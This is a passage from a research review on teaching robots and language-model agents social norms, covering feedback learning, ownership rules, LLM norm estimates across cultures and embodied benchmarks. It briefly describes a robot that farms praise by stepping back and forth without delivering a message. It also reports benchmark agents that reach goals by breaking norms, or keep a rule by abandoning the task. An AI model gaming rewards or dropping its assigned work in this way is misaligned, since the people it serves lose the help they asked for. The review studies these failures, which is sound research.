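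The researchers conclude that copying people's recorded movements can't recover the logic behind their coordination. But they found the three principles by analysing those same recordings, so the information was there. Their analysis succeeded because it compared successes with failures, which the copying programs were not trained to do. It is also unclear whether the principles are norms in the sense of demands that people make on each other. The game rewarded smooth crossings, and nobody asked the players whether they resented a driver who refused to yield.

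## Teaching by instruction and feedback during the task

People in a household can tell a robot what to do while it works and comment on what it has just done. Najar and Chetouani's (2020) survey, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, distinguishes these signals by their timing. An instruction specifies the action the agent should take next. Feedback is about an action the agent has already taken, and can be evaluative ("that was good") or corrective, meaning it also specifies the right action.

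An instruction identifies one action among all those available, while an evaluation covers only the action the robot tried. If the robot has 14 options and the teacher says "no" to one, 13 are still possible. But an evaluation, like a rating, can show that an action is unacceptable, while an instruction, like a demonstration, shows only what the teacher prefers.

### One likelihood for both

A learner can use both signals if it has a formula for how probable each one is under a given set of values. For instructions, it can use the noisy-choice rule. For evaluations, it can treat zero as the border between acceptable and unacceptable:

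P(instruction to do a) ∝ exp(β × value of a)

P("bad" after a) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × value of a))

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) models ratings by dividing a scale into grades at cut-off points. The second formula is a simple case of this model, with two grades and one cut-off.

Suppose the message robot's owner is on a video call, which is a new context for the robot. It considers three possibilities equally likely:

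| Possibility | Announce aloud | Tell the owner quietly | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other callers must not overhear | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| Quiet is nicer, but announcing is fine | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Nobody may disturb a call | −3 | −2 | 2 |

The owner says "tell me quietly" about one message. When another arrives, the robot announces it and hears "that was bad". With β = 1, its beliefs would be:

| Possibility | After the instruction alone | After the evaluation alone | After both |
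|---|---|---|---|
| The other callers must not overhear | 57% | 47% | 90% |
| Quiet is nicer, but announcing is fine | 42% | 6% | 8% |
| Nobody may disturb a call | 1% | 47% | 2% |

The instruction makes a ban on disturbing calls very unlikely, but it is almost as consistent with a mere preference for quiet as with a norm. The evaluation shows that announcing is unacceptable, but not whether the robot may speak at all. Together, the instruction and evaluation leave one likely explanation.

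### What human teachers do

Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues (2022), in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, found that people teaching norms to a simulated robot naturally combined instruction and feedback, and chose between them based on how expert the robot seemed and how its learning was going.

In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could instruct the robot or evaluate the actions it proposed, and 89.5 per cent did both. Their choice between the two depended on the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and the progress they had seen. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that teachers respond to their growing trust in the robot.

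A teacher's choice of feedback method is itself evidence. If an owner who usually comments starts giving instructions, the robot may have done worse than it estimated. The framework of Jeon and colleagues can use such choices if it assumes that people choose their type of feedback by the noisy-choice rule. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, caution that teachers differ in personality, style and goals, and may not always choose that way.

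### Why praise is not a fixed reward

The main difficulty with evaluations is that they depend on what the teacher expects of the learner. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) formalised two hypotheses about how teachers expect a learner to interpret praise and punishment. The learner might try to collect as much reward as possible, which Ho, Cushman and colleagues call reinforcement, or it might treat each reaction as information about which action is right, which they call communication.

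The difference matters when a robot can repeat its actions. Suppose the owner says "good" (+1) whenever the message robot steps towards the study, and a mild "hm" (−0.5) when it steps back. A robot that tries to collect praise can step forward and back indefinitely, gaining half a point each time, and never deliver the message, while one that treats the reactions as information learns to walk to the study.

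Praise can also change while the norm stays the same. One account is that people react to an action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than what the learner usually does:

feedback = value of the action − average value of the learner's current behaviour

For an urgent message that isn't private, the household rates announcing at 3, telling the owner quietly at 1 and waiting at −3. A new robot that picks actions at random averages 0.33, so telling the owner quietly is 0.67 above its average and earns mild praise. After some training, the robot announces 90 per cent of the time and tells the owner quietly the rest, which raises its average to 2.8. Telling the owner quietly now earns −1.8, and praise for announcing has shrunk from 2.67 to 0.2. A robot that recorded these reactions as fixed rewards would conclude that the norm had changed.

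Hsiung and colleagues describe COACH, a program that treats feedback as an advantage and uses it to adjust the agent's behaviour directly. Its developers found evidence that people can give this kind of feedback. In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) report that treating evaluations as information about the right behaviour has generally worked better than adding them to the reward.

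A robot could try to recover the ratings by adding its own average back to each reaction, but this works only if the teacher has the same average in mind. If the owner still thinks the trained robot acts at random, telling the owner quietly gets a reaction of 0.67. The robot would add 2.8 and infer a rating of 3.47, which is off the household's scale and far above the true rating of 1.

### Simulated teachers in a grid world

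Hsiung and colleagues tested how different teachers affect a learner that uses both instructions and evaluations. The learner moved through a grid of 5 by 10 coloured cells and had to reach a goal while avoiding cells of prohibited colours. It estimated a reward for each of five colours, worked out the probability π of each action from those rewards, and acted. The teacher then responded, and the learner adjusted the rewards to increase one of these terms:

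after an instruction: log π(instructed action)

after an evaluation: f × log π(action taken)

Here f is the teacher's score. A positive score makes the action more likely in future, and a negative score makes it less likely. The learner planned again after each adjustment.

The term for evaluations isn't a true likelihood when f is negative. An instruction has less effect as the learner comes to follow it, but a negative evaluation keeps its full effect however rare the action becomes. This may do little harm in practice, since a teacher can't criticise an action the learner no longer takes. Unlike the formula for "bad" above, the term also doesn't record that an action is unacceptable.

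The researchers programmed six teachers. One only gave instructions, naming the best action each time. The others gave scores, and differed in whether they took the learner's current behaviour into account and how far ahead they looked. Two of them show the contrast most clearly:

| Teacher | Learner that plans far ahead | Short-sighted learner |
|---|---|---|
| Scores actions against the learner's current behaviour, looking far ahead | Reaches the goal but commits many violations | Commits few violations but hardly ever reaches the goal |
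| Scores each action on the assumption that ideal behaviour will follow, with a penalty for immediate violations | Reaches the goal with few violations | Commits few violations but reaches the goal less often |

The learner treated each score as a rating of its latest action alone, as the more successful teacher intended. The other teacher's scores also reflected the learner's habits and the distant future. The result therefore shows only that this learner misinterpreted feedback based on its progress, not that such feedback is uninformative. This is a serious limitation, since real teachers do respond to progress.

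The researchers also had a simulated teacher switch at random between instructions and the more successful kind of evaluation. All the mixtures worked well. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the learner reach the goal. The best compromise was 70 per cent instruction and 30 per cent evaluation. Human teachers might do better because they choose when to use each method, or worse because they may not know the right answer at every step, whereas the simulated teachers always did.

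### Whole rooms and single steps

Rosen and colleagues found that a robot in a grid world learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable to pass through, instead of commenting on how it moved within a room.

This is probably because a comment on a single step is ambiguous. Suppose the message robot turns towards the bedroom and hears "no". The owner may mean that the bedroom is off limits, or only that the robot is taking a detour. If the owner objects to 90 per cent of steps towards a forbidden room and 60 per cent of detours, one "no" raises the robot's estimate of the probability that the bedroom is off limits from 50 to 60 per cent, and five raise it to 88 per cent. The instruction "Stay out of the bedroom" removes the ambiguity at once and applies to every route through the house.

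Feedback about rooms also lets the robot rely on its existing planner for navigation, so the teacher only has to supply the norm. The method works less well when the norm applies to something smaller than a room. If the robot may enter the bedroom but must not approach the bed, feedback on the whole room will be either too strict or too lenient.

### What the teacher thinks the robot has learned

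To adapt to a robot's progress, a teacher has to guess at it from the robot's behaviour. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and compared when each robot updated what it had learned and when its teacher could see a change.

In some studies, the robot learned nothing, but scripted movements and gaze made it look responsive, and teachers still exaggerated their demonstrations and adjusted their timing for it. In others, the robot learned only after the teaching had ended. Its teachers couldn't see what it still needed, so they tended to give redundant or overly cautious demonstrations. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the timing of input matters more than the amount. Their review isn't systematic, and several of its comparisons rest on one or two studies, so this conclusion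 is plausible but not established.

The timing of updates can also distort the robot's estimate of how strong a norm is. Suppose the message robot processes its feedback overnight. The owner corrects it in the morning, sees the same mistake at noon and scolds it more sharply. The robot could take the sharper tone as a sign of a stronger norm, when the owner is annoyed that it seemed to ignore the first correction. A simple remedy is for the robot to say what it has understood and when it will change, such as "I won't announce messages during calls, starting tomorrow."

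Robots can also coach the people teaching them. In Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023), *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, a robot gave people feedback on their demonstrations in a driving simulator. The demonstrations improved in two respects, and the robot then learned new tasks better, although the evidence for better learning is weaker (p = 0.045).

Another remedy is to let people teach in their own way. The robot in the study by Najar and colleagues could detect gestures such as pointing but was not programmed with their meanings. It learned these during the task by checking which interpretation led to good results, then used each gesture as an instruction wherever it appeared. The robot therefore needed fewer teaching signals. However, this method requires another source of evaluation, which a household robot learning its first norms may not have. Tarakli (2026) proposes a system that interprets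 the varied spoken feedback children give. In a related experiment, people who were more involved in the teaching felt more invested in it, but whether they viewed the robot positively depended strongly on its transparency and behaviour.

In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) tested whether teaching a robot affects people's trust in it. They found that teaching can restore and increase that trust even when the robot makes mistakes.

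### Mixing more kinds of teaching

The same approach extends to other signals. Baur and colleagues combine demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops, modelling each with its own formula. In their model of stops, a supervisor becomes more likely to intervene as the agent's mistakes accumulate.

Each signal left out different information. Demonstrations showed the reward along the expert's path but little about the rest of the grid, while stops showed what to avoid but not what to do instead. Using all four signals together gave scores of 95 to 100 in three grid worlds, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is approximately the best possible. Using only the best single signal gave scores between 78 and 95, depending on the world.

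Part of that gain came from having more data. When Baur and colleagues kept the total amount of feedback the same, a single informative signal often beat a mixture in the grid worlds. In more complex control tasks, mixtures matched or beat the best single signal.

Mixing also protected the learner against bad assumptions about its teachers. In two of the grid worlds, the learner kept at least 90 per cent of its performance when it misjudged how people give comparisons, ratings or stops. When it underestimated how error-prone the demonstrations were, it kept only 38 to 50 per cent. An instruction enters the calculation the same way as one step of a demonstration, so trusting instructions too much could reduce performance just as much. All the feedback in these tests was simulated. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) warn in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* that each type of human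 feedback may have its own biases.

A teacher also has to decide what kind of feedback to give and in which environments. In one example from *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most when the teacher could give only five pieces of feedback, because each demonstration contains many choices. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best. But even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. A household that teaches the message robot only when there are no guests can't show it how much guests matter.

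The researchers therefore wrote a program that picks a few environments that reveal different things about the reward, then chooses the feedback to give in each. In grid worlds it had never seen, a learner taught this way earned as much reward as the best possible behaviour would, while a learner given the same amount of random feedback did clearly worse. The program needs a teacher who already knows the true reward function, which no household can write down. Still, a family could apply the main idea by correcting the robot in varied situations, such as when guests are there or someone is asleep.

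### From a starting set of norms to a working robot

Malle and colleagues proposed a staged method in which a robot makes most of its mistakes before it meets anyone, because correcting it in real situations means letting it make real mistakes. Designers first identify the norms of the community where the robot will work, using listing and recognition experiments, training manuals and interviews. These norms form a starting norm base, which a program without a body uses to plan its actions. People from the community then correct its plans in a norm-learning game. Later rounds add abilities such as recognising scenes and understanding speech, and move the game into virtual reality. A physical robot starts work only after tests show that it reliably follows the norms and that people trust it.

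In the game, a teacher might tell a nursing robot that it is at the front desk and has to take medication to a patient's room. The robot proposes a series of actions. Malle and colleagues expect three kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | How the teacher corrects it |
|---|---|
| The robot misjudges the context | Says that this isn't the patient's room, and perhaps how to tell |
| It doesn't know a norm | Says that collecting pain medication requires the chief physician's permission |
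| It gets a norm's strength wrong, and plans to walk through an open door without announcing itself | Says that announcing itself matters more |

They also suggest treating efficiency as a mild norm, with a strength of perhaps 0.3, so teachers can correct the balance between speed and politeness in the same way.

The game is especially useful for teaching prohibitions, because a robot can propose a forbidden action without harming anyone. The robot can also compare all its teachers' answers and ask about contradictions.

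By 2020, Malle and colleagues had carried out only parts of the first stage: the listing and recognition experiments, and studies of the words people use for stronger and weaker norms. The experiments used everyday scenes rather than a hospital. The planning program and the game were still designs, the virtual-reality version was in development, and a full test had not yet been done. Since then, in *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, people have corrected a robot's proposals much as they would in the game, and Rosen and colleagues have developed a learner that could use such corrections. Both studies used simulated robots.

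### A robot that learns what belongs to whom

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019) taught a physical robot this way in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, though only norms about property. Their opening example is a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and is told, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot can learn from this that the mug belongs to Casey, that it mustn't pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

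Their system stores the three kinds of information separately: a probability that each person owns each object, a list of permissions for particular objects, and general rules such as "do not throw away anything that someone owns". If it calculates a 75 per cent probability that Alexis owns a wallet, it assigns the same probability to this rule protecting the wallet. It leaves the wallet alone if that probability is above a threshold the user sets.

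The system learns rules from both examples and direct instruction:

- When someone forbids an action on an object, it starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything. It then adds conditions, such as "if owned by Casey", until the rule covers the new example and as few permitted ones as possible.
- When someone permits an action that a rule forbids, it carves out an exception.
- When someone states a rule, it may add conditions to fit earlier examples, but it never broadens the rule. "Don't touch my stuff" may really mean "while I'm using it", but it hardly ever means "don't touch anyone's stuff".

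The system can also use its rules to infer who owns what. If the only rule against throwing things away covers owned objects, and someone stops the robot from throwing away a can, somebody probably owns the can. But the rules could also be incomplete. Tan and colleagues use a heuristic to choose between these explanations. If more than 10 per cent of the permissions people have given conflict with the rules, the system looks for new rules. Otherwise, it revises its beliefs about ownership.

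They tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks, three people and three norms, such as a ban on collecting red blocks. The table shows how often the learned rules were right about whether an action was allowed:

| Share of blocks with known permissions | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| 25% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

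Assuming that everything is allowed would be right 58.3 per cent of the time. With few examples or uncertain owners, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones, even when their predictions were right. Such rules could fail on new objects.

In another test, the system had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and someone corrected each mistake. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. When the task was to collect the blocks, the averages were 6.3 and 8.75. None of these tests measured how much faster the system learns norms when people state rules as well as giving examples, which is the main appeal of combining rules and examples.

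The researchers demonstrated that combination on Baxter, a two-armed robot. When it tried to throw away a red object, a user said "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter stopped, predicted that the other red objects were also his, and left them alone. A second user then asked it to throw away one of the first user's objects, and it refused. But when the second user claimed that the object was his alone, Baxter threw it away. A household robot would need to check such a claim against what it already knows, or at least ask the first owner.

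## What large language models know about norms and how they act on them

Baxter had to learn from its users that people object when a robot throws away their things. A robot that runs on a large language model could probably have predicted this before learning anything from its users. People often write about conduct when they give advice, complain about neighbours or describe embarrassing dinners. A model that learns to predict such text also learns which judgements usually go with which actions and places.

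*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* describes the view that these models are a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", because so many people contributed to the text they are trained on. On this view, the more often people endorse a statement in the training data, the more likely a model is to accept it. If so, models should be least accurate on norms so obvious that hardly anyone writes them down.

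A robot can treat the model's guess as if it were a number of ratings it had already collected:

estimate = (m × model's guess + sum of local ratings) / (m + n)

Here n is the number of local ratings and m is the number of ratings the model's guess counts as. Suppose the model guesses that a household would rate announcing a private, urgent message at 1, but every member would rate it at −1. If m is 2, three ratings are enough to make the estimate negative. If m is 6, it takes seven ratings, and the robot may have embarrassed several people by then. So a designer needs to know how accurate the guesses are.

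### Predicting the American average

Strimling and colleagues asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation in the US survey, on its scale from 0 to 9. They asked five times per combination and averaged the answers. The estimates explained 89 per cent of the variance in the real averages.

They also compared the model with each of the 555 participants by measuring how far each person's ratings lay from the group averages. GPT-4.5 missed by 0.68 points on average, less than any participant did. When the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, it still beat 553 of them. They then repeated the test with three models released later in 2025:

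| Model | Average error | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, whole numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

OpenAI has retired GPT-4.5, and all three companies have released newer models since.

GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91 per cent) but had a larger average error. It was better at ranking scenarios by how appropriate people find them, but worse at placing them on the scale. The ranking matters most when a robot is choosing between announcing and whispering, but a systematic error on the scale could change its decision about whether an action is acceptable at all.

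Beating every participant is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants gave their own views and the researchers scored them on how close those views came to everyone else's. Suppose three people rate an action at 2, 6 and 7. The average is 5, so a model that answers 5 has no error, while the three people miss by 3, 1 and 2 points even though they haven't misunderstood anything.

Single ratings in the survey scatter around the average with a standard deviation of about 2 points, so one rating typically misses the average by about 1.6. The average of six people's ratings would typically miss by about 0.65, roughly as much as GPT-4.5 did. The model's guess is therefore about as informative about the American average as six ratings. That is useful to a robot that has no ratings, but far less informative than the survey's 40 or so ratings per combination.

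Strimling and colleagues reply that the comparison is still fair because people who rate the appropriateness of, say, singing on a bus are estimating the shared norm, not just stating a personal preference. This is plausible for many of the scenarios, but people can also know that they are stricter than their neighbours and rate by their own standard. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ and suggest giving people the same task as the models.

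In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, the same group asked 320 people to estimate the population's averages and compared their estimates with those of six models. The models still clearly outperformed the average person, so their advantage does not come only from the mismatch between the tasks. Many people gave extreme answers, treating a behaviour as simply right or wrong, even though the question was about an average.

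### Errors that models share

The scenarios that GPT-4.5 misjudged most include some very ordinary ones. It predicted 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated at 7.72. The later models came much closer on that one, but other errors persisted:

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
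| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants rated reading in church with hymns and scripture in mind, while most of the models rated it as reading a book brought from home. Mumbling sounds bad in general, but in a cinema it is the considerate way to talk. Films and novels may also make kissing at the movies seem more acceptable than it is to people sitting nearby. These explanations are guesses, but in each case the model's rating seems to reflect the phrase's usual associations rather than what the behaviour amounts to in that place.

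Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60, with an average of 0.49. (A little of this correlation comes from chance errors in the human averages, which affect every model's measured error equally.) A robot therefore gains little by averaging several models' answers. If four models have equally large errors that correlate at 0.49, averaging reduces the typical error by only 21 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the errors were independent.

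People's errors are much more independent of one another than the models' are. In the study with 320 people, individuals' estimates were much less accurate than the models', but averaging people's estimates greatly improved accuracy, while averaging the models' barely helped. Combining people's and models' estimates worked better than using either alone. This is a good reason for a household robot to ask even a few residents, since they are unlikely to make the same mistakes as its model.

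### Differences between societies

A household also has a culture, and models are much worse at predicting how norms vary between cultures. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with the 150 scenarios and 90 societies of the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They asked four models to estimate the average rating in each named society, on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. For each scenario, they then compared how widely the estimates and the real ratings varied between societies, and calculated how well the two correlated:

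| Model | Variation between societies, as a share of the real variation | Correlation with the real pattern | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The models made societies look much more alike than they are, and often ranked them wrongly by strictness. Noise in the survey explains little of these errors. After the researchers corrected for it, the models' ratings showed 47 to 54 per cent of the real variation between societies, and the correlations rose only to between 0.26 and 0.40. All four models also rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did on average, by 0.19 to 0.64 points, so a robot that relied on them would tend to be too strict.

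Their knowledge was uneven. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on scenarios that people find vulgar, no better on those that people find inconsiderate, and somewhat worse on those that seem to lack sense. This may be because people write more about how cultures differ over vulgarity.

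This is a problem for robots, because vulgarity is the objection that depends least on the setting. Judging whether an announcement will disturb someone requires knowing what is considerate, and the models' cultural knowledge is weak in that area. However, the survey covered only 15 behaviours, so the pattern could partly reflect which ones the researchers included.

Asking the models in the local language helped a little. In 16 societies, it raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22 to 69 per cent of the shortfall in variation. But greater variation didn't always make the answers more accurate. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the models reproduced this difference in either English or Arabic.

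When the researchers named no society, the models' answers most resembled their own answers for the United States, except for one model, for which the United States came second. A robot in Nairobi or Seoul would therefore probably start with a model's idea of American social norms if its designer did not specify the location.

A designer who knows that the models understate cultural differences might be tempted to stretch them. That would make things worse. Suppose the real differences between societies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and take GPT-5's average figures of 49 per cent and 0.27. These are the average squared errors of four ways of using its estimates:

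| How the robot treats the model's cultural differences | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Ignores them and uses the worldwide average | 1.00 |
| Uses them as they are | 0.98 |
| Doubles them | 1.43 |
| Halves them | 0.93 |

Doubling the differences makes them about the right size, but it mostly magnifies errors because so many of the differences are in the wrong direction. Even the best option is only 7 per cent better than ignoring culture.

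The models were far more accurate at ranking scenarios by how acceptable people in a given society find them. A robot can therefore start with the model's general ranking of actions and learn the local differences from the people it lives with. The model's guess is worth six ratings when estimating the American average, but the robot should give it less weight when estimating a household's norms, because the household can differ from its country and the model can be wrong about that country.

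### Reaching the goal and breaking the norm

A model that predicts ratings well may still not act on them while doing another task. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models ordinary tasks without mentioning the relevant norm. In one task, the model controls an agent that has to reach a trash bin across the road. The agent can get there by walking straight across or by using the crosswalk.

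The benchmark has 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 types of task. In each scene, the model receives a picture from the agent's point of view, a second picture that labels the objects with numbers, and a list of possible actions. It plans a series of actions, sees the result, and can revise the plan, for up to three rounds. The researchers checked that every scene has a solution that completes the task without breaking the norm. They scored only the model's actions, not its written statements about being polite.

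GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each attempted every scene under three conditions. In one they received only the task. In another they also got a broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules." In the last, the researchers stated the rule, such as to use the crosswalk:

| Condition | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 24.7% | 20.3% |
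| Broad reminder | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Rule stated | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Given only the task, the models reached the goal 67.4 per cent of the time. In 779 of the 1,650 attempts (47 per cent), they reached it by breaking the norm. The reminder adds no information about the scene, yet it raised compliance by 19 percentage points. So in many cases the models could work out the norm but didn't until they were reminded.

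The results varied greatly between tasks. The first three columns of figures show how often the models followed the norm, and the last shows how often they also reached the goal once they had the rule:

| Task | Task only | Broad reminder | Rule stated | Rule stated, goal also reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% | 29.3% |
| Waiting in a queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% | 32.0% |
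| Not interrupting a conversation | 68.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% | 42.7% |
| Giving way | 38.0% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Approaching before talking | 33.3% | 31.3% | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| Turning off the tap | 21.3% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 38.7% |
| Returning a shared object | 0.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Washing used dishes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.7% |
| Staying out of private rooms | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% | 47.3% |
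| Respecting belongings | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 59.3% |
| Giving priority to an elder | 7.3% | 32.0% | 49.3% | 49.3% |

In the conversation task, the agent is lost and has to ask someone for directions without interrupting people who are talking. Stating the rule raised compliance to 92.7 per cent, but success at both following the rule and completing the task fell from 56 to 42.7 per cent. The agent seems to have often followed the rule by asking nobody. Zhao and colleagues found the same shift in their analysis of failures. As the hints became more explicit, the share of attempts that failed because the model missed the norm fell from 47.3 to 12.5 per cent, while the share that failed because it gave up either the goal or the norm for the other rose from 6.8 to 21.9 per cent.

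The scores of zero for dishes and shared objects may overstate how little the models know about these norms. In those tasks, the agent has to do something more after finishing what it was asked to do, such as washing a plate after eating the bread on it. The attempt ends when the model decides that the task is complete, so a model that takes the request literally stops too early, even if it knows the norm. Zhao and colleagues compare the models only with each other, so we don't know how well people would do with the same pictures and list of actions.

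### Why describing the scene helped

To find out what the models were missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro three further kinds of help. In one condition, they described the relevant facts of the scene without stating the norm, for example that there is a marked crossing between the agent and the bin. In another, a search program supplied five general norms. In the last, a small model called NormPredictor looked at the picture and wrote a hint:

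| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| Hint from NormPredictor | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Rule stated | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The description raised compliance almost as much as stating the rule, while the general norms hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's main difficulty is identifying which visible facts matter, rather than a lack of general knowledge about norms. For example, a model may have learned that pedestrians use crosswalks but fail to connect the stripes in the picture with its errand.

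I think this is largely right, but the comparison favours the descriptions. The people who wrote them knew the norm and had already picked one relevant fact out of a cluttered room, which is most of what makes the task hard. Some descriptions go further. The one for private rooms says that the model needs to consider whether to enter even though the bedroom door is open, which nearly gives the answer away.

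The general norms, however, may often have been irrelevant, since nobody checked what the search program found. They came from *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 155,000 norms for situations such as cafés, classrooms and hospitals. The researchers gave annotators a setting and a behaviour, and asked in what circumstances people would expect the behaviour, accept it or find it out of place. For example, drinking coffee in a café is normal for a customer but not for a barista at work.

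The method is good at finding interactions between features of the context. In another example, a waiter may drink soda, and people may generally drink soda while working, but a waiter may not drink soda while working. Separate rules for waiters and for work would not reveal this exception.

However, other people judged only about half of the entries they checked to be fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in background. For instance, one annotator knew that Cambodians honour their ancestors at New Year and another didn't. Five entries from such a collection can easily leave out what matters in a particular scene, so the experiment doesn't show that a better search would fail.

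NormPredictor is a more realistic test of what a robot could do on its own, because it receives only the picture and the task. Zhao and colleagues trained it on separate images paired with descriptions of the relevant facts and norms, and it named the right norm in 67.3 per cent of the scenes. With its hints, Gemini achieved the goal and followed the norm in 46 per cent of scenes. That fell to 15.8 per cent when NormPredictor was not shown the picture, so the hints did depend on what was visible. The hints helped much more in some tasks than in others, with Gemini succeeding at both in 94 per cent of the scenes about giving way but only 16 per cent of those about private rooms.

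### When norms conflict

Each scene in *NormAct* has one main norm, while *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses situations in which norms conflict. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud. Helping at once would be cooperative, but keeping away would be safer, so the best answer is to get to dry ground first and help from there.

The benchmark has 1,853 questions about 1,077 short clips filmed from the point of view of someone taking part. For each, the model picks the most appropriate next action from five options, picks the best justification for it, and lists every sensible option. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both the action and the justification right 53.7 per cent of the time, compared with 92.4 per cent for people. GPT-4o scored 39.8 per cent. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may be smaller for current ones.

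The human score is high partly because of how the researchers built the benchmark. They required two people to agree on each answer, settled the remaining disagreements themselves, and discarded more than half of the original material. The benchmark therefore covers conflicts that most people resolve in the same way and omits those that members of a household disagree about.

Rezaei and colleagues examined the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70 per cent of the errors to judgements about norms, and less than 25 per cent to misreading the video. A model can recognise everything in a picture and still not realise which part matters, so this finding need not contradict *NormAct*, where describing the scene helped so much. In *EgoNormia*, GPT-4o's score dropped from 39.8 to 21 per cent when another model's written description replaced the video. That description was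 detailed, but it wasn't written to pick out facts that bear on a norm. The descriptions in *NormAct* probably helped because they did pick out those facts.

Rezaei and colleagues also raised GPT-4o's score from 39.8 to 49.2 per cent by showing it, before each question, the five most similar cases from the rest of the benchmark. Randomly chosen cases raised it only to 41.3 per cent. A similar solved case shows the model how people weighed the competing norms, which it would have to work out for itself if given only a general norm. A household robot could likewise look up the last few times someone corrected it in similar circumstances.

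### A week in a simulated home

*NormAct* and *EgoNormia* test isolated moments, but a home robot has a history with the people it serves. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates six weeks of household life, each with different residents or a different theme. A language model controls the robot, which can talk, search rooms, knock on doors, carry objects and operate appliances. Other language models generate the residents' reactions.

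In one example, a resident tying their shoes says that it is raining. If they have said before that they cycle to work, the robot should bring a rain jacket. If they drive, it may not need to bring anything.

The benchmark scores 750 episodes. Where possible, it checks what the robot did and where objects ended up. A language model judges the conversations, and its verdicts agreed with the majority of three human judges about 90 per cent of the time. These are some of the results:

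| Model | All episodes | Episodes with several people's interests | Episodes with household-specific norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% | 77% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 82.0% | 71% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.3% | 71% | 82% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.1% | 63% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.0% | 65% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.9% | 62% | 78% |
| Kimi K3 (best open model) | 69.3% | 56% | 72% |
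| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 13% | 37% |

Except for GPT-4o, these models are newer than those in the other two benchmarks, but OpenAI has since released a later version of GPT-6 Astra.

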